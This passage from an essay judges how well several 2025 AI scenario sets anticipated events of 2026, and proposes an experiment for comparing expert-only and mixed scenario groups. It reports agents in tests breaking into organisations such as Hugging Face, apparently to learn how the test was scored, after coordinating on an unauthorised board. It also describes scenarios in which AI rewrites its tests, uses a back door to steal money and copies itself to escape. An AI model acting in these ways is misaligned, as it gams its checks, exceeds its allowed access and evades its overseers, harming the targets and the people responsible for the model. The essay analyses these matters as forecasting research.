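The best-known successes of scenario work are also hard to judge. Admirers often cite Shell, and also the Mont Fleur scenarios, which explored South Africa's future after apartheid. Cairns and Wright doubt that Mont Fleur brought long-term benefits to the population, noting that South Africa had since slipped in an index of perceived corruption and stood 105th of 156 countries in the UN's *World Happiness Report*. But a country's ranking has many causes, and South Africa might have done worse without the scenarios. Shell's profits also have many causes,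 so they are not good evidence that its scenarios helped.

### Two events of 2026

The most obvious potential benefit of varied scenario sets is coverage, which can be roughly checked for AI. Three sets from 2025 (AI 2027, the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, and AI Pathways) came out before two developments that surprised many people in 2026.

The first was that AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic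 disclosed similar incidents, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

The second was that developers called for a slower pace. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies coordinate on how fast they advance. ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*).

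Vague anticipations are easy to find and worth little. Almost everybody who wrote about AI in 2025 expected more hacking and more worry. Eli Lifland, of the AI 2027 team, describes the trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Writers who stay vague are more likely to be right, but detail gives readers definite hypotheses to consider, even when each is unlikely. An anticipation counts as specific here if it includes who acts, what they do and why, so that events could have contradicted it. The closest passages in the three sets are these:

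| Set | Agents breaking into organisations during tests | Developers calling for a slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | January 2027: a safety team finds that a model could hack into servers and copy itself | July 2027: companies that have fallen behind ask for rules to slow the leader |
| The Centre's Diplomacy scenario | Late 2027: a released model copies itself to rented servers and steals money | February 2029: the most safety-conscious company asks for a ban on models above a certain capability |
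| The Centre's Take-off scenario | 2029: agents that users have set loose roam the internet | Late 2027: the leader's closest rival urges the government to slow progress, and officials ignore it |
| AI Pathways (announcement) | Nothing; one pathway is about AI that assists and doesn't act autonomously | Nothing about developers' demands |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) correctly predicted in *AI 2027* that the training that teaches an AI to program and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. But in their story, the safety team establishes only what the model could do, and governments carry out most of the cyberattacks. They also thought that an AI with hidden goals would probably not try to escape, because its developers might notice, though they listed reasons why they could be wrong. The events of 2026 don't settle that question, because the agents that attacked Hugging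 Face were far weaker than the AI in that part of the story, and the attack seems to have been about a test rather than escape.

The Centre for Future Generations came closer in its Diplomacy scenario. A user tells an AI agent named Nova to make fast profits by trading cryptocurrency. Nova pursues the goal illicitly, using a back door it had built into the company's systems months earlier. Its copies set up a shared memory and steal about $140,000 before the company, warned by an outside research group, shuts them down. Several details resemble the attack that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 and OpenAI traced to its own agents on 20 July. In both cases, agents pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means and coordinated with one another, and outsiders noticed before the developer did.

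But Nova is a product on sale to millions of people, and it steals money. In the same scenario, AI systems also cheat in training by rewriting the tests that check their answers. The Centre's team thus included both parts of the event, the cheating and the break-in, but never combined them. An official who had prepared for Nova would have monitored products after release and might have paid less attention to a laboratory's test environment.

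On the second development, the Centre's scenarios are fairly specific about who would speak up and why. In Diplomacy, the company appeals for a halt because it can no longer keep its newest model safe, and it wants the halt to cover models used only inside companies. Amodei's proposal was milder and came more than two years earlier. In both of the Centre's scenarios the company asks alone, whereas in 2026 the main rival of Amodei's company agreed within days. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected a different motive. In their story, the companies that ask for rules do so because they can't compete, and the leader sees no reason to stop while it is winning.

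AI Pathways is harder to score because it explores two directions that AI could take. The Foresight Institute's interviewees mostly liked Tool AI as an interim stage before more advanced AI. This preference resembles what developers asked for in 2026, but it wasn't a prediction that the heads of AI companies would ask for it publicly.

### How much the check can show

The Centre's better result doesn't prove that its method was better. It published ten endings, compared with two in AI 2027, so it had more chances of a match. Its set also includes Plateau, in which progress has flattened further by late 2026, so a reader in 2025 would have had to prepare for that as well as for the ending that matched better. Two of the people who wrote AI 2027 advised the Centre, so the two sets are not independent.

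The choice of events favours experts as well. AI safety practitioners had for years discussed runaway agents and calls for a pause. A similar check for AI's effects on village schools or benefit offices might have found nothing in any of the three sets.

In hindsight, anyone can find something in a long scenario that resembles what happened, just as basketball fans, in an example of Wright and Goodwin's, see winning streaks in shots that follow no pattern. A fairer check would mix real events with invented ones and ask readers who don't know which are which to look for matches in the scenario. If they found as many matches for the invented events, the matches for the real ones would mean little.

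Warnings are hard to grade for accuracy because a good one can prevent what it predicts. Wright and Goodwin mention that a forecast of an election victory can change how people vote. If a scenario about a biological attack persuades governments to screen DNA orders, the attack may never happen, and someone grading the scenario later would count it as wrong.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have compared scenarios written by experts alone with scenarios written by mixed groups and then checked both against later events. Without that comparison, the case that outsiders improve a set's coverage rests on the arguments and small studies about what they contribute. James Derbyshire and three colleagues argued for more experiments in the field in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023). One on this question could run as follows:

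1. The organisers write one brief, with the same subject, horizon and number of scenarios for every group.
2. They recruit practitioners and outside participants and assign them at random to expert-only or mixed groups of equal size.
3. Each group estimates probabilities before and after writing its scenarios.
4. Two or three years later, people who have seen none of the scenarios list the developments that mattered, including some outside the AI industry.
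5. Readers who don't know which groups were mixed decide whether each set contains a specific anticipation of each development, and count the specific claims that turned out wrong.

Without the last count, a group could win by writing down everything it could think of. The organisers would also need a third kind of group, of experts from several professions. If mixed groups did better than engineers alone but no better than groups of engineers, lawyers and teachers, the benefit would come from variety in general rather than from including people outside the profession.

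The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30% of expert-only groups and 50% of mixed groups anticipate a given event. The organisers would need about 93 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Counting several events would reduce the number somewhat. Comparing one expert set with one mixed set, which is all a typical project could fund, would provide almost no evidence.

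An easier but cruder test will soon be possible with existing stories. The 119 Europeans who wrote about AI and the news in 2023 set their stories five years ahead, so readers can compare both the stories and what experts wrote about the news at the time with events in 2028. The experts had different instructions, so the result would be suggestive at best. Lasting effects on decisions would take longer to measure. Cairns and Wright think researchers would need to revisit a broad sample of projects ten years or more after they ended.
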